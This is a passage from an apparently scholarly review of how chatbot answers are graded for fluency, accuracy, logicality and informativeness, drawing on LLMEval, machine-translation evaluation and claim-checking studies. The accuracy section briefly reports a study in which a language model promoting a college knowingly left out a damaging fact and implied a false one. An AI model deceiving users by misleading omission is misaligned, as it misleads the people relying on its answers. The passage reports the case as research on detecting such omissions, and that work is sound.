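The experts' ratings have the same problem in a milder form. They rated the language of fluent answers with major errors at 1010 and that of answers with grammar mistakes at 992, nearly the same. Wu and Aji took this to mean that people are not very sensitive to language errors. A halo effect, in which a bad overall impression of an answer lowers its language score, would produce the same pattern.

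Translation researchers had met this difficulty years earlier. They traditionally scored a translation for fluency and adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it keeps. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that the two scores were highly correlated and suspected that the distinction "might be false". Denkowski and Lavie, in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, give a more charitable explanation. Readers cannot get much meaning out of a badly scrambled sentence, so its low adequacy score may be deserved. In many languages, a small change in word order or a word ending can also change the meaning. Scores on two criteria can therefore be correlated because the qualities themselves are, and we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether graders are confusing them.

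### What a total hides

If every model scored about the same on a criterion, that criterion would be useless for comparing them. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in LLMEval's first edition by comparing the best and worst of the 12 models on each criterion, using the scores from onsite staff. The table adds the same gaps for the 20 models in the second edition. Because accuracy had a longer scale there, the last two columns give each gap as a share of the range of possible scores.

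| Criterion | First edition, gap in stars | First edition, share of scale | Second edition, share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.853 | 43% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 0.776 | 39% | 39% |
| Logicality | 0.585 | 29% | 24% |
| Fluency | 0.462 | 23% | 16% |
| Harmlessness | 0.138 | 7% | not scored |

Informativeness and accuracy separated the models best in both editions. On harmlessness, even the lowest-scoring model in the first edition got 2.826 out of three stars. The second edition dropped harmlessness because its questions were academic, not because the scores were so close. A criterion with almost no spread can still be worth keeping as a safeguard, because a later test might include a harmful model. These results apply only to the models and questions tested, and the students who wrote the questions were not particularly trying to provoke harmful replies.

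A wide gap also doesn't show that separate scores add anything to a total, since several criteria could all put the models in the same order. In the first edition they nearly did, so for deciding which model is better, four scores were hardly more useful than one. The 12 models form 66 pairs, and in 57 of them one model scored higher than the other on all four criteria (accuracy, informativeness, fluency and logicality). Any total that gives some weight to each criterion would rank those pairs the same way. The choice of weights could affect only the other nine pairs, six of them among the bottom four models, whose overall scores lie within 0.03 stars of one another.

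The separate scores are more useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with a model. NewBing, Microsoft's search chatbot, scored 0.20 stars below Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen on informativeness and 0.08 below it on accuracy, but 0.02 above it on logicality. Its developers could learn from these scores, but not from the overall scores of 2.464 and 2.523, that its weakness was uninformative answers rather than poor reasoning.

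Single answers differ more than averages do, and a total score for a single answer can hide a great deal. Suppose someone asks why the Moon changes shape and gets two replies.

- The shadow answer: "The Earth casts a shadow on the Moon. As the Moon travels around us, more or less of it falls into the shadow, so we see a crescent, a half or a full disc."
- The sunlight answer: "Sun always light one half of Moon. Moon go round Earth, we see this half from new angle each night, so shape change."

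The shadow answer is well written and its conclusion follows from its premise, but the premise is false, because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the phases. Under the point scheme of LLMEval's second edition, a grader could give it 1 point out of 5 for accuracy and the full 3 each for fluency, logicality and informativeness. The sunlight answer is correct but clumsy and a little sparse, so it could get 5 for accuracy, 1 for fluency and 2 each for logicality and informativeness. Both answers would total 10 out of 14.

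A strict grader might avoid this tie. Under GPT-4's instructions, an answer earned the third star for informativeness only if its information was "correct and sufficient", which would bring the shadow answer down to 9. But the criteria on the project's page, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, require only that the answer provide sufficient information, so a grader who follows them could give it all three stars for informativeness.

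### Weighted sums, minimum requirements and profiles

Whether the two Moon answers tie depends on how the designer of the benchmark combines the scores.

| Method | Shadow answer | Sunlight answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLMEval's sum | 10 | 10 |
| Sum with accuracy counted twice | 11 | 15 |
| Sum, with zero for any answer below 3 on accuracy | 0 | 10 |
| Profile: accuracy, fluency, logicality, informativeness | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 1, 2, 2 |

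LLMEval's sum already gives accuracy extra weight. On the first edition's scale, which gave every criterion up to three stars, the shadow answer would win by 10 to 8. Doubling the points for accuracy puts the sunlight answer ahead, but a partly correct answer with full marks on the other criteria would then tie with it at 6 + 9 = 15. Under any weighted sum, polish can make up for errors, and the designer can only change how much polish it takes.

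A criterion's share of the points can also differ from its share of the difference between models' scores. Fluency is worth 21% of the points for a subjective question. In the second edition, the top model, GPT-4, averaged 12.6 points on these questions, and the bottom model, BELLE-7B-2M, averaged 9.6. Accuracy accounts for 52% of that difference, informativeness for 27%, logicality for 14% and fluency for only 7%. Every model got between 2.57 and 2.90 points for fluency, so the criterion mainly raised all the totals by about the same amount, which made weak models look better on an absolute scale.

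A minimum accuracy score prevents other qualities from making up for a false answer. If the scheme gives zero to every answer below 3 on accuracy, the shadow answer gets zero however fluent it is. This suits medical or legal questions, where a well-written falsehood can do harm, but makes little sense for a poem. It also makes the whole result depend on the accuracy score, on which GPT-4 and people were often two points apart in LLMEval. Under a plain sum, a two-point disagreement usually changes an answer's total by two points. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the minimum, the disagreement changes the sunlight answer's total from 10 to zero.

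A profile reports the four scores without a total. Wu and Aji favor this because it is unclear which criterion should take priority, and the right priority depends on the use. Their examples are an accurate, detailed explanation of black holes that is no use to an eight-year-old, and a draft email that contains a mistake but still saves its sender some work. However, a profile does not always produce a ranking. Neither Moon answer is better on every criterion, so the reader has to choose. That may be easy for a teacher who wants facts for a lesson, but a company picking one of twenty models needs some rule. Denkowski and Lavie describe the same problem in translation, where researchers who tune automatic measures to human scores must first combine fluency and adequacy in some meaningful way.

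Publishing the score for each criterion along with the total and its weights avoids most of the difficulty, because readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. LLMEval published all of these in both editions, which made the calculations above possible.

### The cost and the noise

Translation researchers used separate criteria long before anyone graded chatbots, but largely gave them up. In 2006 and 2007, the annual evaluation at the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, now the Conference on Machine Translation, had people score each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy. In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues also had them rank translations of the same sentence, and of short phrases within it, from best to worst, with ties allowed. These rankings were a form of overall judgment because the instructions named no criteria. More than 100 people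 spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments of translations between English and French, German, Spanish and Czech.

To measure agreement, Callison-Burch and colleagues gave some sentences to several judges and repeated 10% of each judge's items without warning.

| Task | Same verdict from two judges | Kappa between judges | Kappa of a judge with their own earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 40.0% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
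| Adequacy, 1 to 5 | 38.0% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Ranking whole sentences | 58.2% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Ranking phrases | 69.3% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Ranking was also faster. Judges took 26 seconds to score a sentence for fluency and adequacy, 20 seconds to rank a sentence and 11 seconds to rank a phrase. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested replacing the two scales with ranking.

This is good evidence that the overall judgment was less noisy, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the scales. Judges differ in severity, and ranking cancels that out while a five-point scale doesn't. When the researchers converted the scores into rankings, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. They called the increase minimal, yet it closes about a quarter of the gap with sentence ranking for fluency and more than half of it for adequacy. The judges also had almost no instructions on matters such as how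 many grammatical errors separate "good" from "non-native" English, so many of them made up their own rules. A rubric might have helped. Judges also gave two scores in the 26 seconds, but only one verdict in the 20 seconds.

LLMEval's results point the other way. In its first edition, the model rankings from GPT-4's star scores and people's star scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for pairwise comparison with an overall judgment. However, onsite staff gave the stars, while crowd workers and members of the public made the comparisons, so the lower correlation may come from less careful graders rather than the format.

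The translation evaluations followed the 2007 advice and made ranking the default in 2008. It was the only method of human evaluation from 2011 to 2015. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the earlier five-point scores had been inconsistent and unpopular with the judges. Each judge's scores were also skewed in a different way, so there was no clear way to combine them.

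Ranking also produced low agreement between judges. Kappa was 0.37 again in 2008 and fell to 0.32 in 2009, when more systems were producing similar translations. Denkowski and Lavie describe three translations of a short sentence that differ in one word. One translates the word wrongly, one drops it and one leaves it untranslated. Judges could not order them consistently, and calling all three a tie gives developers no information. Each judge still had to decide which faults matter most, now alone and for each sentence. Conflicting rankings are also harder to use than conflicting scores. Averaging a 2 and a 4 for adequacy gives a reasonable estimate, but if one judge prefers A and another prefers B, the two verdicts cancel out.

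In 2017 the organizers moved their news translation task to a single score from 0 to 100 for adequacy. Evaluation has since become more detailed again, by marking individual errors rather than going back to two scales. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. Error Span Annotation, a cheaper method, leaves out the types. The annotator marks each error and its severity, then gives the whole translation one score. According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), this method produced higher agreement than MQM and was 32% faster. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the time saved mainly to dropping the error types, the part of MQM that most resembles separate criteria.

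Scores calculated only from the marked errors, though, worked less well than the final scores annotators gave after marking them. Finding the errors first seems to make the overall judgment better informed. This suggests that graders of open-ended answers could list the faults and then give one score, which would take less work than using four separate scales. The gain might be smaller than for translations, because open-ended answers often have no source text to check against.

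In the 2025 evaluation, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation for all but two of the language pairs that people judged, and MQM for those two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). None of these changes has solved the problem of noise. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025), which reviews two decades of adequacy scales, rankings and 100-point scores, still lists "struggling with inter-annotator agreement" among the lessons.

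## Fluency and accuracy

Graders disagree partly because researchers use the same criterion name for different things. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on text generation, of which 165 reported an evaluation by people. Those 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, each of one criterion, under 204 different names. Using whatever definitions and instructions the papers gave, the researchers sorted the evaluations into 71 distinct criteria.

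"Fluency" had 15 meanings, more than any other term. Some papers used it to mean correct grammar, others used it to mean ease of reading or resemblance to human writing, and many combined two or three of these. "Accuracy" had four meanings. Three concerned how well a text matched the data or document given to the program, and the fourth concerned whether a reader could tell which object a phrase referred to. Papers that checked whether a text was true called that criterion something else.

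These counts are rough, because for 279 of the 478 evaluations the papers gave no definition of the criterion, and for 311 they left out the question that raters answered. When the researchers tested their sorting on ten other papers, they agreed poorly on which criterion each paper had measured, with an alpha of 0.25 even among the five who agreed best.

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) extended the list to 111 criteria. It quotes three papers that all report "fluency". One gives no real definition, one defines it as being grammatical, and one defines it as following both the grammar and "the correct logic". *Rubrik's Cube*, a 2025 rubric for rating explanations, leaves fluency out. The paper reports that researchers had almost never given raters of translations a proper definition of fluency, and that one definition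 it found overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness.

### What fluency covers

LLMEval defines fluency as whether an answer follows the conventions of natural language. A good answer should be easy to understand, without convoluted or ambiguous sentences. The star levels are narrower:

- One star: many grammar errors.
- Two stars: generally fluent, with some grammar errors.
- Three stars: fluent and in line with how people write.

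No rating on this scale fits a convoluted sentence with perfect grammar. Two stars is wrong because the sentence contains no errors, and three is wrong because people don't write that way. Graders have to choose one anyway, and they will choose differently.

The table separates fluency's neighbors with four short texts about the seasons.

| Quality | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Freedom from grammatical errors | "The north lean to the sun in June." |
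| Readability | Whether a reader can take it in without going back | "The north, which the tilt that the axis has turns sunward, is warm in June." |
| Coherence | Whether the sentences form an ordered, logical whole | "The north is therefore warm. However, it leans toward the sun. The axis is tilted." |
| Style | Which of several acceptable wordings the writer chose | "Up north you get loads of sun in June." |

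Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made similar distinctions by damaging one quality at a time in a summary of a conversation about buying a tablet. They damaged grammaticality with wrong verb forms, misplaced words and spelling mistakes. To damage fluency but keep the grammar correct, they added repetition, awkward passives and inversions such as "Better than Apple are other brands". They treat grammaticality as part of fluency, so a grammar mistake should lower both scores.

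The boundary between fluency and coherence is the least settled. SummEval's definition of fluency, which Haldar and colleagues reproduce, covers only the quality of individual sentences. Howcroft and colleagues define a fluent text as one that flows well and is more than a sequence of unconnected parts. Five perfect but unconnected sentences would get full marks under SummEval's definition and poor marks under theirs. *MENLO* (2025), a project on judging answers in 47 languages, also lists disconnected ideas among the faults that lower a fluency score. The narrower definition suits a benchmark like LLMEval that also scores logicality, because under the wider one a disjointed answer loses marks twice.

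Style differs from the other three because neither end of its scale is better in general. Belz and colleagues classify qualities such as simplicity separately, since a children's book needs more simplicity than a legal contract. A chatty sentence is no less fluent than a formal one, but it may not suit the reader who asked.

### Hard cases for fluency

The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. It would get three stars for fluency under LLMEval's star levels, although LLMEval's definition of fluency includes being easy to understand. It would lose marks under Hu and colleagues' more detailed definition, which requires "clear meanings". Full marks for fluency seem right, with the penalty falling on logicality or accuracy, so that the scores show the problem is in the content and not the language.

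Native speakers can judge fluency reliably only in their own variety of a language. For example, "the car needs washed" is ordinary English in Scotland and western Pennsylvania but an error almost everywhere else. MENLO's rubric penalizes "improper regional variants" such as "lift" for "elevator", so graders can apply it sensibly only if they know where the reader lives.

Learners' mistakes are different, because no community of speakers uses them as a convention. In the five-point guide of *LingGen* (2024), a sentence containing "she decide to walk in the park because nice weather" gets a 3, since its meaning is clear. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) asks raters to look for phrasing that might indicate a machine or a non-native speaker, which makes them guess about the author instead of judging the text. A grader who dislikes the smooth style of chatbots could mark down a faultless answer for sounding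 like one.

E. E. Cummings broke grammar on purpose when he began a poem with "anyone lived in a pretty how town". LLMEval's first edition included poetry questions, and a grader who counted errors would give this line one star on its scale. But if the user had asked for a poem in the manner of Cummings, a poem with correct grammar would fail to meet the request.

So a grader sometimes has to see the question to judge fluency. Haldar and colleagues left the source article out of their fluency prompt because they considered fluency a property of the summary alone. That is reasonable for news summaries, which all follow the same conventions, but open-ended answers range from recipes to sonnets. LLMEval's prompt included the question.

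Many summarization programs of the SummEval period wrote everything in lower case. SummEval's definition of fluency counts capitalization errors, and the rubric that Haldar and colleagues gave their automated graders allows a 5 only if there are no formatting problems. Yet the lower scores mostly describe grammatical errors, and lower-case text is easy to read. The experts evidently overlooked the missing capitals, since they gave most summaries a 5. A grader who followed the rubric strictly would give far lower scores, which may be one reason automated graders had negative agreement with the experts on fluency.

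MENLO's rubric lists many capitalization errors as a sign of the lowest score out of five. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) tells raters to ignore stray spaces and odd characters, and to treat simple English as equal to complex English. Capitalization was not an issue in LLMEval's first edition because all questions and answers were in Chinese, which has no capital letters.

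Researchers now use fluency less often as a grading criterion. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. The use of fluency declined sharply for dialogue, probably because current models seldom write badly. It also declined for summaries, which researchers increasingly checked for factual errors and omissions.

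### Four things that accuracy can mean

Zhang and colleagues define accuracy in LLMEval as the correctness and reliability of the information in an answer, which should be "factually reliable". Accuracy has three levels, from completely wrong to completely correct. The definition concerns factual truth, but graders can compare an answer with things other than the facts.

Suppose a user supplies an article and asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and how long it is. The bridge opened in 1932 and is 1,149 metres long. The article gives the right length but the wrong opening year, 1923, which is when construction began. The benchmark's answer key contains the same mistake.

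| Standard | Compared with | "It opened in 1932." | "It opened in 1923 and is 1,149 metres long." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The world | Right | Wrong date |
| Agreement with a key | The stored answer | Wrong date | Right |
| Faithfulness | The article | Wrong date | Right |
| Completeness | Everything the user asked | Half the answer | Complete |

Graders in LLMEval often used an answer key. For questions with a definite answer, they received a hint, which the GPT-4 prompt called "the correct answer". If the hint is wrong, a grader who trusts it will mark down a true answer. In LLMEval, completeness is mostly part of informativeness, but the phrase "completely correct" could easily suggest to a grader that nothing should be missing.

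LLMEval's first edition used one definition of accuracy for factual questions, translations and summaries. A translation should be faithful to its source, even where the source is wrong. Whether faithfulness is also the right standard for a summary of a false article depends on what the reader will do with it. A summary that begins "According to the article, the bridge opened in 1923" is both faithful and true if the article says so, even if the date is wrong.

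LLMEval's middle level, partially correct, covers both an answer with nine true claims and one false claim and an answer with one true claim and nine false ones. That breadth may help explain why GPT-4 and people often chose different levels. Counting claims would separate the two answers, scoring them 90% and 10%, but would treat all errors as equal. If an answer about paracetamol gets nine facts right but gives the maximum daily dose as 40 grams instead of 4, the mistake could kill someone.

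Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. An answer that presents either view as settled is inaccurate about the state of the debate, even if that view later turns out to be right. A grader with a firm opinion may instead score the answer by whether it agrees with them. It is safer to check the facts the answer relies on, such as whether a study it cites found what the answer claims.

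An answer can be true but misleading. *DECOR* (2026) describes a language model that had to promote a new private college. The model knew that the college had no elite partnerships, but it left this out and wrote that the college was "actively expanding" them. *ASSERT* (2026) calls this a misleading omission, an incomplete response that creates a false impression about something important, and warns that counting false statements would miss it.

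An answer can leave out facts without misleading. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) measured how many facts survived when language models discussed news stories and ethical cases. The more facts were lost, the more often the remaining facts misled, but the correlations were weak (−0.31 for news stories and −0.26 for ethical cases). Which facts are missing therefore matters more than how many. Under LLMEval's scheme, an answer that misleads by omission could get full marks for accuracy and lose a star only for informativeness, just as a short but accurate answer would.

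### Checking an answer claim by claim

A single accuracy score does not show which part of an answer is wrong. Since 2023 many researchers have instead split answers into single claims and checked each one. Take this answer: "Mount Everest, on the border between Nepal and China, is 8,849 metres high. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were the first to climb it, in 1952." It contains four claims:

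1. Mount Everest is on the border between Nepal and China. (True)
2. Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high. (True)
3. Hillary and Tenzing were the first people to climb Mount Everest. (True)
4. Hillary and Tenzing climbed Mount Everest in 1952. (False: it was 1953)

The score is the share of claims that are true, here three out of four, or 75%.

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model first pick out the sentences that state something checkable. The model then rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "Mount Everest", and works out how the parts of the sentence relate before splitting them. It can also stop and report that a sentence contains no verifiable claim or cannot stand alone. Another step searches for evidence on each claim, and a model or a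 person judges the claim.

The size of the pieces changes the score. If claims 3 and 4 stay together, the answer gets two out of three. If the checker judges whole sentences, the answer gets one out of two. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows why neither large nor small pieces are always better, using a sentence that gives the population of France as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. If the checker removes these qualifications, it may compare the figure with one that includes those departments. If it keeps everything together, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* keeps the qualifications attached to the main claim but marks each one separately, so an answer with the wrong year loses only part of the credit.

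A plain share of true claims also rewards saying little. The one-line answer about the seasons, "Because of the tilt of the Earth's axis", scores 100%. Some methods correct for this by setting a target number of claims, $K$. If $S$ of an answer's $N$ claims are true, then

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

$P$ is the share of claims that are true, $R_K$ is the progress toward the target of $K$ true claims, and $F_1$ is high only if both are. With a target of ten, an answer consisting of one true claim gets an $F_1$ of 0.18, while an answer with eight true claims out of ten gets 0.80. Liu and colleagues avoid this correction because the choice of $K$ is subjective. In a benchmark that scores informativeness separately, the correction would also make the accuracy score depend on length again.

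### How well claim checking works

Automatic checking works well on simple biographies. Liu and colleagues tested three automatic checkers on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The checkers' scores had Pearson correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with human scores and differed from them by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. The conditions were favorable, since everyone in the set has a Wikipedia article to check against. The people also scored by splitting the text into facts and counting, so the result shows that machines can do this procedure much as people do, but not that the count matches a reader's judgment of a biography's accuracy.

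Splitting answers into claims seems reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. Only one claim did not match its answer, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

People can also check claims consistently, but slowly. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators reviewed about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 research sessions by AI agents. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.83, and each pass took 25 to 50 hours.

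Results are much worse where facts depend on one another. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split summaries of television episodes and books into events, shuffled the events, and had a language model turn them into a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, and she later goes out with John. In the reordered version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. Each event still happened, but the new order makes Amy seem to blame.

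Researchers measured how often a checker scored a true summary higher than a reordered one, where guessing would give 50%. Four methods that checked sentences or facts separately scored 50% to 57%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached 64% when it compared the whole text with the source, and a stronger current model might do better. A checker that never compares one claim with another cannot catch falsehoods created by reordering, however strong the model behind it. It also misses omissions, because it examines only what the answer contains.

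*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a checker will penalize answers unfairly if it treats examples and hypotheticals as factual claims. For instance, "Imagine a bridge that opened in 1900" is not an error even if no such bridge exists.

The remaining difficulty is finding a reliable source. Methods for checking long research reports often test only whether the cited source supports a claim. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, argue that the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that many claims in such reports have no citation. Their checker reads whole documents and searches repeatedly. On claims from research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier method that matches claims to short search results.

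### Graders who do not know the answer

LLMEval gave its graders hints for factual questions, programming and mathematics. Without the hints, human graders gave scores that were 9.79% higher on average, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to graders missing factual errors.

In the first edition, onsite staff gave the 12 models an average of 2.24 stars out of three for accuracy. If the effect of grading without hints applies to accuracy, it would have added about 0.22 stars to that average, roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and the next model in the overall ranking. The average would rise by that much if one answer in nine went from one star to three.

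Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers they used, which criteria's scores rose or whether the difference was statistically significant. Some of the 9.79% could also be undue harshness with hints rather than leniency without them. A grader with a hint may mark down a correct answer because it differs from the hint, as the automated grader did with replies about statutes that were less specific than the official answer. Having experts score the same answers would have shown how much each effect contributed.

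Still, leniency is the more likely explanation. Graders who do not know the subject will seldom find a reason to take a star off a plausible answer. They can still judge the writing, so their accuracy scores partly reflect fluency. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as correct ones, fit this description.

The bias would differ between models. Suppose model A is wrong in 10% of its answers and model B in 30%, and the graders notice half of all errors. They will record error rates of 5% and 15%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If B's errors are subtler and the graders notice only a tenth of them, B will appear to be wrong in 3% of its answers, which is lower than A's 5%. Graders who do not know the subject therefore favor the model whose mistakes are hardest to spot.

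Even experts can misjudge the accuracy of claims in their own fields. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists and let them choose the reports they felt most confident about, in fields where they had published. The researchers mixed in some claims whose status they already knew, four in five of which contained a planted error. Working unaided, the experts were right on only 60.8% of these, so they probably accepted many of the planted errors. In later rounds, an AI checker that disagreed with the current verdict had to submit its evidence, and the experts decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, they were right on 90.9%.

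A hint lets a grader check a fact only if it contains that fact. The hint for LLMEval's question about enzymes mentions only that they fall into "several main types", so a grader who relied on it could not have noticed that GPT-4's answer left out a class.

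## Logicality and informativeness

Non-experts can judge logicality if it means only that the steps of an answer follow from one another. A grader who knows nothing about enzymes cannot tell that an answer has left out a class of them, but may still notice that it contradicts itself or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. Judging whether the answer is also right takes subject knowledge, and LLMEval's wording leaves open whether logicality includes this.

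### What logicality covers

Zhang and colleagues define logicality, which they also call logical coherence, as whether an answer is "logically rigorous and correct". A good answer should follow logical principles and show clear reasoning. The star levels are:

- One star: confused and full of logical flaws.
- Two stars: some logical issues.
- Three stars: logically sound.

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A grader who knows this definition of "sound" will take off a star for a false premise, while one who reads the word as everyday praise may not. "Correct" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the reasoning or the answer.

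Four short texts show how the qualities that graders might call logical come apart.

| Text | True premises | Valid steps | No contradiction | Clear order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All metals are solid at room temperature. Mercury is a metal, so it is solid at room temperature." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "To simplify 16/64, cross out the 6 in both numbers. That leaves 1/4." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
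| "So the third angle is 80°. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°. The other two are 40° and 60°." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The museum is open every day. It is closed on Mondays." | Not both | No steps | No | Yes |

The mercury text, like the shadow answer about the Moon, is well reasoned but starts from a false premise. If accuracy has its own score, the text should get full marks for logicality and the lowest mark for accuracy.

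The fraction text gets the right answer by luck, because the same method of crossing out shared digits turns 13/39 into 1/9, although the fraction equals 1/3. If the pupil adds, "because you can always cross out a digit that appears in both numbers", the step follows from the stated rule, but the rule is false. The same mistake then counts as an error of accuracy instead of logicality, only because the pupil wrote more down.

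The triangle text is logically valid, because the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, but a reader has to go back and rearrange it. LLMEval's definition of logicality includes clear reasoning, so two stars seems fair.

A contradiction also affects accuracy, however the rubric is worded. At least one of the two sentences about the museum must be false, so the text should lose marks for accuracy as well as logicality, even if the grader doesn't know when the museum opens.

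Some texts contain no argument. LLMEval's first edition scored poems, stories and translations for logicality, but a poem about autumn has no reasoning steps to check. Most graders will give it three stars by default, and some may take a star off for a strange image, but neither score measures reasoning.

### Grading the reasoning apart from the answer

When a solution ends in the right answer, graders may never check how it got there. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with mathematics problems and correct solutions, mostly from two standard benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They kept each final answer but damaged the reasoning in one of four ways:

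- They removed a fact from the question that the solution relies on.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a language model write a circular solution, which asserts the answer instead of deriving it.

Sun and colleagues gave nine language models and 195 people six graded examples as a guide, then had them grade solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. They counted a grade as right if a flawless solution got 3 or a flawed one got less. The models and people also solved problems from the same sources.

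| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading flawless solutions | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading solutions with a wrong answer and wrong reasoning | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading solutions with a right answer and damaged reasoning | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 did worst on the damaged solutions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. People graded only problems derived from GSM8K, on which the models also did better than on MATH, so the comparison between people and models is not exact.

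The models mostly caught circular solutions but did poorly on solutions with a missing step, where people were close to chance. This is partly because a missing step is a matter of degree, since every written argument skips something. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used the opposite rule for physics solutions and did not count an omitted proof as an error. Either rule is reasonable, but Sun and colleagues had told their graders which one to use.

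In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, found the same answer and then overlooked or excused anything odd in the steps, which may explain why they failed. Sun and colleagues also tested this explanation directly in four open models. When they replaced a model's internal representation of the valid answer with that of an invalid one, its verdict on the reasoning flipped in a substantial share of cases.

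A text can sound like an argument without giving one, as in a circular solution to a word problem. Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the problem asks for the number of trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the number must be 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it doesn't contain. The grade has some basis, because the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, but this confirms the answer without deriving it. A circular argument is also formally valid, because every statement follows from itself. The solution would therefore pass a rubric that only checks for false steps, but not one that requires reasons.

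Sun and colleagues introduced flaws on purpose, whereas Yeadon and colleagues looked for naturally occurring ones in three leading models' 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They found 130 solutions with no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. About one in six of the right answers came with faulty reasoning.

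They then asked eight language models to find the flawed solutions. Telling these graders the correct answer raised the share they caught by 30 percentage points among flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 24 that ended in a right answer, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

In a further test, the researchers gave seven of the graders a false answer labelled as correct. When it matched a flawed solution's wrong conclusion, the graders flagged 66 percentage points fewer of those solutions than when they had the true answer. When it conflicted with a flawless solution, they flagged 58 points more, and in 83% of the new cases they blamed a step in the middle of the working. The mismatch in the conclusion had led them to find fault with the reasoning. LLMEval's GPT-4 prompt included the correct answer and asked for all the scores at once,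 so its logicality scores may partly reflect whether a response's conclusion matched that answer.

People struggle to locate errors too. In the physics study's pilot, six annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. The annotators also rated coherence, but they chose the same value in 92% of cases, and the researchers dropped the rating because it carried almost no information.

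Flawed reasoning often looks orderly. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) scores each step of a solution separately for correctness, relevance and coherence. In solutions with a wrong final answer, the steps scored higher on average for relevance and coherence than for correctness. Orderly presentation can also mislead graders. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automated grader without context such as a reference solution gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs with polished presentation and fundamental logical errors.

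### What informativeness covers

LLMEval defines informativeness as whether an answer provides "sufficient and meaningful information" that is useful and relevant to the person asking. The star levels are:

- One star: lacks necessary information or is off-topic.
- Two stars: not enough information for a complete answer.
- Three stars: "Information is correct and sufficient."

Suppose someone asks what 200 °C is in Fahrenheit. "392 °F" is short but sufficient. A paragraph about the astronomer Anders Celsius contains far more information, much of it probably new to the asker, but none of it is relevant. "You have a Celsius figure and want the Fahrenheit one" is relevant but contains nothing new. "Multiply by 1.8 and add 32" is relevant and possibly new, but it is sufficient only if the asker is willing to do the arithmetic.

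Amount, relevance, novelty and sufficiency can therefore vary separately, and LLMEval's levels mainly measure sufficiency. Relevance appears only in the lowest level, and novelty does not appear at all. The levels also do not penalize excess, so "392 °F" followed by a biography of Anders Celsius could still get three stars. The lower two levels are hard to tell apart, because an answer that lacks necessary information is by definition incomplete.

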